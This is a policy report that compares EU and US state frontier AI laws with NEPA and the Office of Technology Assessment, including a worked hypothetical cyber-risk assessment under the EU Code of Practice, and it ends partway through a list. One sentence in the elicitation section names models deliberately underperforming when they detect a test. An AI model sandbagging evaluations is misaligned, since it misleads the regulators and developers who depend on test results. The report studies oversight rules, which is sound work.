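# How far frontier AI laws work as impact assessment before release

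## What NEPA and the Office of Technology Assessment were built to do

Since 2023, several governments have told the companies that build the most capable AI models to study and document the dangers of those models. How far do these laws work as impact assessments, which are studies of a project's or technology's likely effects completed before the decision to go ahead? The laws are the European Union's AI Act, with the voluntary Code of Practice that developers can follow to show that they comply; California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53); New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act); an Illinois law modeled on California's; and Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023 and President Donald Trump revoked in January 2025.

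The measures in this report all concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The American laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. No legislature passed any of these measures as an impact assessment law, so a fair test needs a standard from outside AI, and the United States has two well-known ones. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) advised Congress on new technologies until it lost its funding in 1995.

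### Risk assessment and impact assessment

In a risk assessment, the analyst starts from a possible harm, estimates how likely and how severe it is, and compares the result with an agreed tolerable level. An impact assessment starts from a decision instead. The analyst describes what will change, for better and for worse, if the project goes ahead, and compares that with what would happen under other options.

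Suppose an agency wants to dam a river. The risk assessment covers the dam failing. If engineers put the chance of a collapse at 1 in 10,000 a year and expect a collapse to kill 200 people downstream, the expected toll is 0.02 deaths a year. If the dam could fail in several ways, they multiply the yearly probability of each by its consequences and add the results. If the total exceeds the safety standard, they thicken the wall or add a spillway and calculate again.

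The dam will also have effects if it works perfectly. The reservoir will flood a valley, and the families who live there will have to move. Salmon will no longer reach their spawning grounds, farmers downstream will gain a steady supply of water, and silt that used to feed the delta will settle behind the wall. Most of these effects are close to certain, and some are benefits, so a calculation of failure probabilities leaves them out. A dam that passes every safety test can still be the wrong thing to build, so an impact assessment covers all these effects and compares the dam with a smaller dam, a different site, a programme to save water, and leaving the river alone. It usually contains a risk assessment as one of its chapters.

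The AI laws tend to use the language of risk. The EU's central term is "systemic risk", which means large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. The American states use "catastrophic risk" for a narrow class of mass-casualty or billion-dollar harms.

### How a NEPA review runs

Congress passed NEPA in 1969, and President Richard Nixon signed it on January 1, 1970. Its central clause requires "a detailed statement by the responsible official" on any major federal action that significantly affects the environment. Officials came to call this document the environmental impact statement (EIS), according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)*.

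Under the compiled text of Congress's *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (2025), a review begins with a proposal, the stage when an agency has a goal, is actively preparing to choose a means of reaching it, and can meaningfully evaluate the effects. The duty to review therefore arises while the choice is still open. It covers private projects over which a federal agency has real control, such as through a permit, but not private actions with little or no federal money or involvement. It does not cover a company that releases an AI model without needing federal permission.

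Agency staff then sort the proposal by the size of its likely effects. Many routine actions need no document because they belong to a "categorical exclusion", a class of actions that the agency has already found to be normally harmless. If staff expect no significant effect, or do not know whether there will be one, they write an environmental assessment. This short public document gives the reasons for either preparing a full EIS or ending the review with a finding of no significant impact. If significant effects are foreseeable from the start, as with a large dam, the agency can go straight to the EIS.

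The full study opens with a notice of intent, which must invite public comment on alternatives and impacts. The agency must also consult every other federal agency with legal authority over the effects or special expertise in them. *National Environmental Policy Act*, a guide from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), describes the next stages under the regulations that governed the process from 1978 to 2025. The agency published a draft, took comments for at least 45 days, and published a final statement responding to them. After a further wait, normally 30 days, the responsible official signed a record of decision stating the choice, the alternatives and the steps to limit harm. The official could still approve the most damaging option, since NEPA does not dictate outcomes.

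Since 2023, NEPA has required agencies to let a project's sponsor prepare its own environmental assessment or EIS under supervision. The agency must then evaluate the document independently and take responsibility for its contents. AI developers also write their own assessments, but under NEPA a public official has to answer for what the company wrote.

### What an EIS must contain

The list of contents stands in section 102(2)(C) of the act, or 42 U.S.C. 4332(2)(C). Congress rewrote it in June 2023, as part of the Fiscal Responsibility Act. In that version an EIS must cover:

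1. the reasonably foreseeable environmental effects of the proposed action;
2. any reasonably foreseeable adverse effects that the agency cannot avoid if it goes ahead;
3. a reasonable range of alternatives that are technically and economically feasible and meet the purpose of the proposal, including an analysis of any negative environmental impacts of not acting, in the case of a no-action alternative;
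4. the relationship between short-term local uses of the environment and its long-term productivity;
5. any irreversible and irretrievable commitments of federal resources.

Several of these phrases limit the requirement. The 1969 text simply required an account of "the environmental impact of the proposed action", and a marked-up copy of the statute from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shows that Congress inserted "reasonably foreseeable" in 2023. The third item is the most important for a comparison with AI laws. It writes the no-action alternative into the statute, so that a reader can compare the proposal with not going ahead. The wording is one-sided, though, because it singles out the harm that comes from *not* acting. For the dam, that might be the smoke from a coal plant that stays open because there is no hydroelectric power to replace it.

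The act also requires agencies to use reliable data and protect the scientific integrity of the analysis. They have to commission new research only if it is essential to a reasoned choice among the alternatives and its cost and duration are not unreasonable.

Delay and bulk were the main complaints behind the 2023 changes. Reviews that needed a full EIS took 4.5 years on average, by a federal count that the R Street Institute (2021), a think tank, cites, and the average statement ran to more than 600 pages, according to the House Natural Resources Committee (2025). Congress answered with caps and clocks:

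| Document | Page limit | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental assessment | 75 pages | 1 year |
| EIS | 150 pages | 2 years |
| EIS for a proposal of extraordinary complexity | 300 pages | 2 years |

Citations and appendices do not count towards the page limits, so the limits shorten the main text more than the study behind it. An agency can extend a deadline by as much time as it needs, after consulting the applicant. If it misses a deadline without extending it, the sponsor can go to court, and the judge must set a new deadline, normally no more than 90 days away. In 2025 Congress entitled sponsors who pay 125 percent of the expected cost of preparing an EIS to receive it within a year of the notice of intent.

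### What became of the regulations

Congress left the details of the procedure open in 1969. The Council on Environmental Quality, a small advisory office that NEPA created inside the White House, filled them in. It first published guidelines in 1970, and in 1977 President Jimmy Carter ordered it to issue regulations binding on every agency. The regulations appeared in 1978 and changed little until 2020, after which successive administrations rewrote them three times.

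President Trump revoked Carter's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The Council on Environmental Quality concluded that without the order it might lack the power to bind other agencies. Its interim rule, *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025), removed the regulations effective April 11, 2025. The council received about 108,000 public submissions, roughly 90,000 of them form letters. None changed its view of its authority, as it explained in the final rule of January 8, 2026, also titled *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026).

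NEPA and its duty to write an EIS remained in force. But the 2025 text of the statute mentions neither a draft EIS nor a record of decision, so once the regulations were gone, those stages depended largely on each agency's own procedures. Many departments, including Energy, Defense, Interior and Transportation, issued new procedures in the summer of 2025. That September, the council followed with a nonbinding template and guidance, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker*.

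Congress then changed the act again through the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which Trump signed on December 3, 2026, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026). Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026) describes the main effects on lawsuits. Opponents of a project now have 150 days to sue over a review, down from up to six years. They must have raised the issue during the comment period and must allege direct harm. A court that finds a review defective can only return it to the agency for correction, and the project may proceed in the meantime. Agencies have until June 1, 2027 to rewrite their procedures again.

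The new law also affects what goes into a review. The bill as introduced would have limited an EIS to effects with a reasonably close causal relationship to the immediate project (Waters 2026, *What NEPA reform could mean for habitat review*). The Senate's version kept limits on the scope and length of reviews (Geman 2026, *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill*), and the House accepted that version unchanged.

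How much of NEPA is left is disputed. In *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, a critical memo on the bill as introduced, Bookbinder (2026) argued that the bill would make NEPA's remaining duties unenforceable. Bookbinder was not very concerned about the 150-day deadline for suing, which gives anyone who has followed a review enough time to decide. The limit on remedies seems more serious. An agency still has to fix an inadequate study, but the project may be half built by then. Supporters reply that the old remedies delayed projects for years even when the agency was in the right. Joule Post cites a Breakthrough Institute study of appeals court cases from 2013 to 2022, in which agencies won 71 percent of the challenges to energy projects, while the litigation delayed those projects by 3.9 years on average.

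### The Office of Technology Assessment

NEPA informs an official's decision about a single project. In the late 1960s, Congress was voting on a wider range of technologies, including supersonic airliners, pesticides and missile defences, while most of the technical expertise was in the executive branch and in industry. Emilio Daddario, a Connecticut Democrat who chaired a House science subcommittee, pressed for an independent source of advice, which led to the Technology Assessment Act of 1972. The Office of Technology Assessment opened in 1974, with Daddario as its first director.

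The act gave OTA the job of providing early indications of the probable benefits and harms of applying a technology. Its staff were to identify impacts, establish cause and effect where they could, look for other methods or programmes that would reach the same goal, compare the impacts of each, and report to Congress.

A Technology Assessment Board of six senators and six representatives governed the office, with each chamber's seats split evenly between the parties. The director sat on the board without a vote. Because neither party had a majority, a study that seemed designed to help one side had little chance of getting started. There was also an outside advisory council, with ten members from the public.

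Most Office of Technology Assessment studies began with a request from the chair of a congressional committee, who could also pass on a request from the senior minority member or a majority of the committee. The board and the director could also propose studies. Staff drew up a plan, and the board decided whether to go ahead. The project team then assembled an advisory panel of outside experts and interested parties. The panel for a study of a medical device, for example, might include manufacturers, doctors, patients and academic critics. Panel members criticised the plan and the drafts, but they did not sign the report or have to agree with it. Other outside reviewers read the draft before the board released the final version. A major study commonly took one to two years.

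OTA reports set out policy options without recommending one. The final chapter typically listed several courses Congress could take, often including leaving the law alone, with the likely consequences of each. The political scientist Bruce Bimber argued in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996) that OTA learned neutrality because it had to please many committees and both parties at once, and any of them could turn against it.

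The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had around 200 staff at its largest and a yearly budget of a little over $20 million in its last years. In 23 years it produced about 750 reports and other studies, on subjects including nuclear war, acid rain, genetic engineering and the reliability of lie detectors. Republicans won both chambers in the November 1994 elections and set out to cut Congress's own spending. Critics complained that OTA's reports arrived too late for the votes they concerned and that other bodies could do the work, and some Republicans thought the office leaned towards the Democrats. Congress withdrew its funding, and OTA closed on September 29, 1995. The 1972 act that created it was never repealed, so the office still exists in law but has no staff or budget.

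### Six questions for an assessment law

Put together, the two models yield six questions that apply to any law of this kind, including one about AI:

1. Does the study come before the decision?
2. Does it cover a wide range of effects?
3. Does it compare options, including not going ahead?
4. Can someone other than its author find it inadequate?
5. Must the decision-maker act on it?
6. Does it inform lawmakers?

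These comparisons mainly use NEPA as it operated from 1978 to 2025, because other countries imitated that version. Its strictest rules were on timing, because a study that comes out with the finished project can explain a choice but can hardly shape it. OTA had no such fixed deadline, but its studies were supposed to be early, and the complaint that they were late damaged the office.

OTA's scope was broader than that of an EIS. An EIS is about the environment, although the council's old regulations had agencies consider indirect and cumulative effects as well as direct ones, according to a table in the Congressional Research Service's *Environmental Reviews and the 118th Congress*. An OTA team could study a technology's effects on the economy, the courts or family life. Comparing options is close to the centre of both models. Risk assessment has least to offer here, since an analyst can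 measure the danger of one design without describing another.

The fourth question is about adequacy, or whether someone with authority judges the assessment complete and sound enough to satisfy the law. Under NEPA, the agency checks the sponsor's work, other agencies and the public comment on it, and a federal court can rule the final version inadequate. Nobody could sue over an OTA report. Its checks were informal and came earlier, from a panel of people who disagreed with one another and a board that neither party controlled.

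Neither NEPA nor OTA created a duty to act on an assessment's findings. An agency must consider its environmental impact statement but may then disregard the findings, and Congress had no duty even to consider OTA's reports. An AI law that made release depend on the assessment's findings would be stronger in this respect than either.

OTA existed solely to inform lawmakers, which NEPA does only incidentally. The 1969 act requires an environmental impact statement when an agency proposes legislation with significant environmental effects, but most statements concern a particular road, mine or dam and are meant first for the official who decides whether to approve it.

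## What the EU requires a developer to write about a new model

The law firm CMS considers Europe's rules on frontier models the most comprehensive, in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*. Most of the detail is in the Code of Practice, because the AI Act is brief. Article 51 of the Act determines which models face extra duties, and Article 55 lists those duties. The Code turns them into a procedure that ends in a written report on each model, called the Model Report.

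### Articles 51 and 55 of the AI Act

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission can also designate a model whose abilities or impact it considers equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts. In practice, the amount of computation used in training decides most cases. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, according to the text of Article 51 reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

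A developer can contest the presumption that a model poses systemic risk because of its size. To succeed, the developer has to show from the model's capabilities that the model poses no such risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

The EU threshold is a tenth of the American one, so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations falls under the EU's rules but not those of the American states. Critics think the EU threshold is out of date. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. Article 51 lets the Commission change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary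 legislation.

Article 55 then puts four duties on the developers of these models. CSET (2025), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, summarises them as follows:

1. evaluate the model in order to identify and mitigate systemic risks;
2. assess and mitigate possible systemic risks;
3. track and report serious incidents;
4. keep the model secure, both digitally and physically.

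CSET called the act relatively vague about how to carry out these duties. A developer that reads only Article 55 would not know how many tests to run, how to judge the results or what to tell the authorities. The duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

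### The Code of Practice and who signed it

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* appeared on July 10, 2025, after independent experts drafted it in consultation with companies and other groups. Its safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out ten commitments for developers of models with systemic risk, each divided into numbered measures. The other two chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to general-purpose models more widely.

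Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance. Developers that sign get a lighter administrative burden and more predictable supervision, because the Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code.

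The Code's stated objectives, however, include the caveat that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the AI Act. That makes the benefit weaker than the "presumption of conformity" CSET had described, under which regulators would treat adherence as demonstrating compliance. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could in principle find that a company had followed every measure and still breached Article 55.

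As of September 2026, the Commission listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and neither Meta nor any Chinese developer is on the list. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that neither have nor plan a model with systemic risk may leave out the safety chapter. The list does not show which of the 21 did so, which makes it a poor guide to how many companies follow that chapter.

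A company that stays outside the Code still has to obey Article 55 and show by other means that it complies. It does not have to produce a Model Report, which exists only in the Code, but it needs some evidence in its place. CSET expected the Code to become a yardstick for these companies too, because it would signal the depth and rigour that regulators look for. The AI Office's first formal requests for information seem to confirm this. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, inferred from them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expects a company either to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way.

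### The assessment, step by step

Signatories run quick, often automated tests throughout a model's development, at trigger points that they choose themselves. Before placing the model on the market, they must also complete a full assessment, in which they identify the systemic risks, analyse each one and decide whether it is acceptable. If a risk is not acceptable, they add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

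The example below follows the risk of a large-scale cyberattack through this procedure, because that risk is no longer hypothetical. TNW's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reported that by September 2026 ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing two models with serious offensive abilities. In the example, an imaginary company is about to release a model that is very good at writing and checking software. All the figures are invented.

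Under Measure 2.1 of the Code, the company lists the risks its model could pose and narrows the list to those that are systemic. It draws on five broad types of risk, what it knows about similar models, reports of incidents, and any information from the AI Office. Four risks, including "cyber offence", are always on the final list. The Code defines cyber offence as the risk of enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including by making them much easier for people who could not otherwise carry them out. The company must therefore assess this risk even if its model is only a programming assistant.

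**Writing scenarios.** Measure 2.2 calls for "appropriate" scenarios for each risk and leaves their number and level of detail to the company. Our example company writes two. In one, a criminal gang with modest skills uses the model to break into hospital networks and lock patient records for ransom. In the other, a well-funded team uses the model to search for unknown flaws in the software that runs a power grid. The later steps build on these scenarios, so an attack that nobody at the company thinks of may never get its own test.

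Measure 3.1 covers information that does not come from the model. Its suggested methods include literature reviews, incident databases, studies of what competing models can do, forecasts, and expert interviews. For example, the company might look up how ransomware gangs got into hospitals and ask security staff which stage of an attack usually stops an amateur. The suggestions also cover surveys and consultations with communities, including vulnerable groups. Consultation is the closest the procedure comes to the public comment period in a NEPA review, but the company may choose other methods instead.

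The testing rules, in Measure 3.2 and Appendix 3, are the most exacting part of the procedure. Tests must be at least "state of the art", which the Code defines as going beyond accepted best practice. They must measure what they claim to measure, give results that hold outside the laboratory, and be repeatable by other researchers. Some testing must be open-ended, so that staff might find abilities nobody thought to look for.

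The company could give the model a set of practice networks to break into. It could also run an uplift study, in which one group of novices attempts an attack with the model's help and another group attempts it without. Testers need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, since a refusal is little evidence of whether the model could have carried out the request. Under the Code, 20 business days is adequate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators must also test the model, with some exceptions.

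A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard enough. The Code therefore requires "elicitation", technical work to bring out the full range of a model's abilities, for instance by giving it better tools or more time. Testers must at least match the effort of the attackers in the scenarios. They must also reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms because it has detected a test. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared this standard with the published practices of eight developers. These included flexible limits on how much text a model could generate in cyber evaluations, which let it work on a task for longer.

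Measure 3.3 covers risk modelling, in which the company works out how the model could lead to harm. For the hospital scenario, analysts would split the attack into stages: choosing a target, finding a way in, spreading through the network, locking the records and collecting the ransom. They would then ask at which stages the model makes a difference. If amateurs usually fail at spreading through the network and the model is good at that, it could have a large effect on the whole attack even if it adds little at other stages.

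Measure 3.4 requires the developer to estimate the probability and severity of harm. Suppose its analysts think that without the model there is a 2 percent chance each year of an attack that costs hospitals €400 million, and that the model would raise this to 5 percent. Expected damage would rise from €8 million to €20 million a year, so they would attribute €12 million a year to the model. Engineers do the same kind of calculation for dam failures.

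The company does not have to do that calculation, though. The Code also accepts a grid entry, such as "unlikely" for probability and "high" for impact, or a one-word score such as "moderate". A company may be more honest using words than numbers when the evidence is thin, and nobody has a long record of AI-assisted attacks to base numbers on. But the AI Office will struggle to compare one company's "moderate" with another's.

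**Setting risk tiers.** The company next compares its findings with limits already set in its safety framework, the standing document on how it manages severe risks. Measure 4.1 requires it to define tiers for each risk in terms of the model's abilities. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. For a risk that the Code does not name, the company may use another criterion if tiers do not suit that risk, but it must use tiers for cyber offence.

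Our company's framework has three tiers:

| Tier | What the model can do | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helps a security professional work faster | Solves half of a set of short exercises |
| 2 | Lets a novice attack a poorly defended network | Solves half of a set of day-long attack tasks |
| 3 | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in well-defended systems | Solves half of a set of tasks that experts need weeks to complete |

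The framework must also outline the safeguards the company would need at each tier and estimate when one of its future models will exceed the highest tier reached so far. The company must justify its claim that using the tiers this way keeps the risk acceptable.

The company must leave a safety margin between the test score and the limit, in case the model improves after the assessment, the tests missed some of its abilities, or users get around the safeguards. The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but gives no figure. Our company treats any score above 35 percent as reaching a tier, although the formal limit is 50. Its model solves 38 percent of the day-long attack tasks, so the company puts it in tier 2 and must apply the safeguards for that tier. These might include filters that block requests for attack code and a rule that only vetted users get the full model. Staff then try to defeat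 the safeguards, and the company assesses the risk again. Under the Code, it may proceed only if it finds that each systemic risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.

The company made all the judgements in this example, choosing the tiers, the tasks, the margin and the meaning of "acceptable". Companies can also loosen their standards when a release is near, because signatories may update their frameworks and need the final version in place only two weeks before release. CSET, which considered it critical that companies define the tiers in advance, was too optimistic in thinking that this prevents it. Signatories do have to document how and why they changed the framework and give the AI Office the new version, so there would be a record of any change to the limits.

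Developers decide what "safe" means, which evaluations count as conclusive and when to stop testing. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. This is only partly right for signatories to the Code of Practice, who must justify their criteria for acceptable risk and keep a record of key decisions in the assessment that the AI Office can request. But the Code does not expressly require them to explain why they stopped testing when they did, and the public has no right to see the record.

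### What goes into the Model Report

The Model Report is the written result of the assessment. Its contents are in Measures 7.1 to 7.5:

1. *A description of the model* (7.1). This covers its architecture, training and abilities, how people are expected to use it, the versions on offer, and the principles and instructions it is meant to follow.
2. *The reasons for proceeding* (7.2). The developer must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins. It must also give the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and describe how it made the decision to go ahead.
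3. *The evidence* (7.3). This includes the risk estimates, the results of the risk modelling, all test results relevant to understanding the risks, the safeguards and their limitations, and the developer's plans for the model over the next six months.
4. *Outside reports* (7.4). The developer attaches any available reports from external evaluators and security reviewers. If no external evaluator took part, it must explain why.
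5. *Changes in the wider risk landscape* (7.5). Examples include a new training technique that makes powerful models much cheaper to build.

The requirement that a developer state when its justification would no longer hold is unusual and useful. Our company might write that the cyber risk is acceptable as long as the filters catch nearly all requests for attack code and no outside tool greatly improves the model's results. If someone then publishes a reliable way around the filters, the case for release fails by the company's own criteria, and the company has to update the report.

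The company must report its test results in enough detail for an outsider to interpret them, including how it ran and scored each test and how it elicited the model's abilities. It must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Unlike a score, a sample might show that the model nearly succeeded or that a software fault cut the attempt short. Because the samples are random, the company cannot pick the most flattering ones. The AI Office can also ask for more. With only five, though, the samples can miss a problem. If one failure in ten came from a software fault, five randomly chosen failures would include none of those cases about 59 percent of the time.

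For the six-month outlook, the developer describes the techniques it intends to use in developing the model further, how future versions might differ in abilities and behaviour, and any new safeguards it plans. The Code treats these plans as subject to change.

Smaller companies may give less detail, and one report may cover several models if the assessment of one cannot be understood without the others. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published an example safety framework for a hypothetical developer, based mainly on the Code (METR, 2025). A later version has sections on what a Model Report should contain and on reports about the risks of using a model inside the company (METR, 2025).

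### The Model Report beside an environmental impact statement

The table compares the contents of an EIS, and the comment and decision stages that accompanied it from 1978 to 2025, with the closest parts of the Model Report.

| Subject | EIS | Model Report | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the project is | Description of the proposed action | Description of the model, its versions and expected uses | Close |
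| Why it is needed | Statement of purpose and need | None | No counterpart |
| Effects | Reasonably foreseeable environmental effects | Estimates and modelling of systemic risks | Partial |
| Harm that remains | Adverse effects that the agency cannot avoid | Risks with safeguards in place, and the limits of those safeguards | Close |
| Other options | Reasonable alternatives, including no action | None | No counterpart |
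| Long-term costs | Short-term uses against long-term productivity | None | No counterpart |
| What cannot be undone | Irreversible commitments of federal resources | None | No counterpart |
| Outside views | Comments from the public and other agencies, with replies | Available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers | Partial |
| Reasons for the decision | Separate record of decision | Justification for proceeding | Close |
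| When the reasoning would fail | No fixed section | Foreseeable conditions that would undo the justification | Model Report asks for more |
| Raw evidence | Reliable data, with supporting material in appendices | All relevant test results and random samples | Model Report asks for more |
| Next steps by the developer | No fixed section | Plans for the next six months | Model Report asks for more |
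| Protection against theft | No fixed section | Security goal and measures | Model Report asks for more |

The Model Report is most like an impact statement in its description of the model, its list of harms and its account of the harm that remains after mitigation. It covers only systemic risks, however, so its account of effects is narrower. If our company's model put thousands of junior programmers out of work, the report would cover this only if the company had identified it as a systemic risk, perhaps under the heading of economic security. The report also has no section on benefits. A model that can find flaws in hospital software can also help hospitals fix them, but the Code covers this defensive value only indirectly, by listing the balance between attackers and defenders among the factors that affect risk.

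The largest gap is that the Model Report does not have to compare options. The company in the example could release its model to everyone, to vetted security firms only, or not at all. It has to justify its choice in the report, but it does not have to show that another choice would have been worse. An EIS on a dam, by contrast, has to consider the option of not building it.

The lack of a section on irreversible steps in the developer's report is also surprising. A developer cannot take back a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, once the public has downloaded them. Elsewhere, the Code does list release strategy as a source of risk, treat harm that is hard to reverse as a warning sign, and suggest holding back public downloads at first as a possible safeguard.

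The Model Report has stricter evidence requirements than NEPA. NEPA makes agencies commission new research only in limited cases, while the Code requires new tests on the specific model, with methods at the forefront of the field. This is partly because hydrologists had studied rivers for generations before anyone wrote an impact statement on a dam, whereas a developer may not know what a new model can do until its staff have tried it.

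A Model Report remains the developer's own document, whereas an EIS that a private sponsor drafts becomes a public body's document. The AI Office receives the report but has no duty under the Code to adopt it or approve it before release.

### What is known about the reports filed so far

The Code gives the public little access to Model Reports. The AI Office gets the full text, redacted only where national security laws require it. The developer has to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information. It does not have to publish a summary if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. CSET criticised these limits for sharply reducing outside scrutiny.

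The European Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that since August 2025 the AI Office has received information from developers and held technical discussions with them about their assessments. The document does not give the number of Model Reports received or identify the models they covered.

Two press reports on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview don't establish whether the company filed a Model Report on it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners early access to the model for defensive cybersecurity work. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns* quoted Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, as saying that the Commission had received "certain information" from Anthropic. Regnier added that the Code obliged the company to assess and mitigate risks even from a service that it might not offer in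 Europe. ICT Business' *EU Pushes for Access to Anthropic's Mythos* reported that the AI Office had held regular technical meetings with Anthropic under the Code since August 2025. Anthropic may not have had to file a Model Report at that stage, because the duty to file depends on placing a model on the market.

More formal contact began on August 24, 2026, when the AI Office sent its first requests for information, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers. Mätzler reports that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

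Outsiders can learn more from documents that companies publish for other reasons. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, an Oxford study, matched measures in a draft of the Code to passages in more than a dozen developers' safety frameworks and model cards, the descriptions that companies release with their models. The study does not judge whether any company complies, and a public model card need not contain what the AI Office receives in private.

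The AI Act's rule on training data shows how more openness about Model Reports would let outsiders check compliance. Every developer of a general-purpose model has to publish a summary of the content used to train it. When enforcement began, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* could list the missing summaries, including one for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, although the company had published one for GPT-5.6 Luna. Nobody outside the AI Office and the companies can compile a reliable list of missing Model Reports.

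## What California, New York and Illinois require developers to write

Under the EU's Code of Practice, a developer writes a long report on each model, and only the regulator is sure to see it. The three American states require much less writing but make most of it public. California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 1, 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect a year later and copy most of California's wording.

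### The bill that California's governor vetoed

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047, a failed 2024 bill that preceded SB 53, as a stricter version of the new law. SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and build in a way to shut the model down completely. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable mass casualties or similar harm. The bill would have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, which went further than NEPA, a law that does not dictate outcomes.

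Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He then asked a group of academics and policy experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, recommended more disclosure by companies, more testing by outsiders, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents.

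SB 53 follows that advice closely. In the law's opening findings, legislators cite the working group's report and credit the group with "sound principles" (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). They dropped SB 1047's ban on risky releases, its shutdown requirement and its yearly outside audits. They kept the 10^26 threshold, although Newsom had criticised regulation by size. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

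In SB 53's findings, the California legislature noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that some developers' reporting was inconsistent and insufficient, so legislators wanted "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". SB 53 therefore makes an existing industry practice a legal duty rather than creating a new kind of study.

### Who has to write

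The law applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the count includes later rounds of training. If a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the first run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law covers the model. A company that only adapts another company's large model is probably outside the law, because a "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, that much computing power.

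California officials cannot extend the law to a model below the threshold, as the European Commission can. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but only the legislature can enact them.

A second threshold depends on money. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large developers have to write about risk:

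| Duty under SB 53 | All frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report with seven basic items | Yes | Yes |
| Four summaries on catastrophic risk, added to that report | No | Yes |
| Published safety framework | No | Yes |
| Confidential summaries on internal use | No | Yes |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| No materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |

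A laboratory that has raised $5 billion from investors but sells almost nothing could release the most capable model in the world without publishing anything about its dangers. Because the size test uses the previous year's revenue, a laboratory whose sales jump from $100 million in 2026 to $3 billion in 2027 would not count as large until 2028. The best-known developers earn far more than $500 million a year, so the gap matters mainly for well-funded newcomers. The legislature knew about the gap. It wrote in its findings that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier and acknowledged that their models may need further legislation later, but it did not discuss small companies at the frontier.

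### The safety framework

A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", SB 53's name for the safety framework. It has to describe the company's approach to ten topics:

1. how it builds national standards, international standards and accepted industry practice into the framework;
2. the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
3. the safeguards it applies once it has those results;
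4. how it reviews the assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house;
5. how it uses outsiders to assess the risks and the safeguards;
6. when it updates the framework, and how much a model has to change before it needs a new transparency report;
7. how it protects the weights (parameters) of unreleased models from theft or tampering;
8. how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
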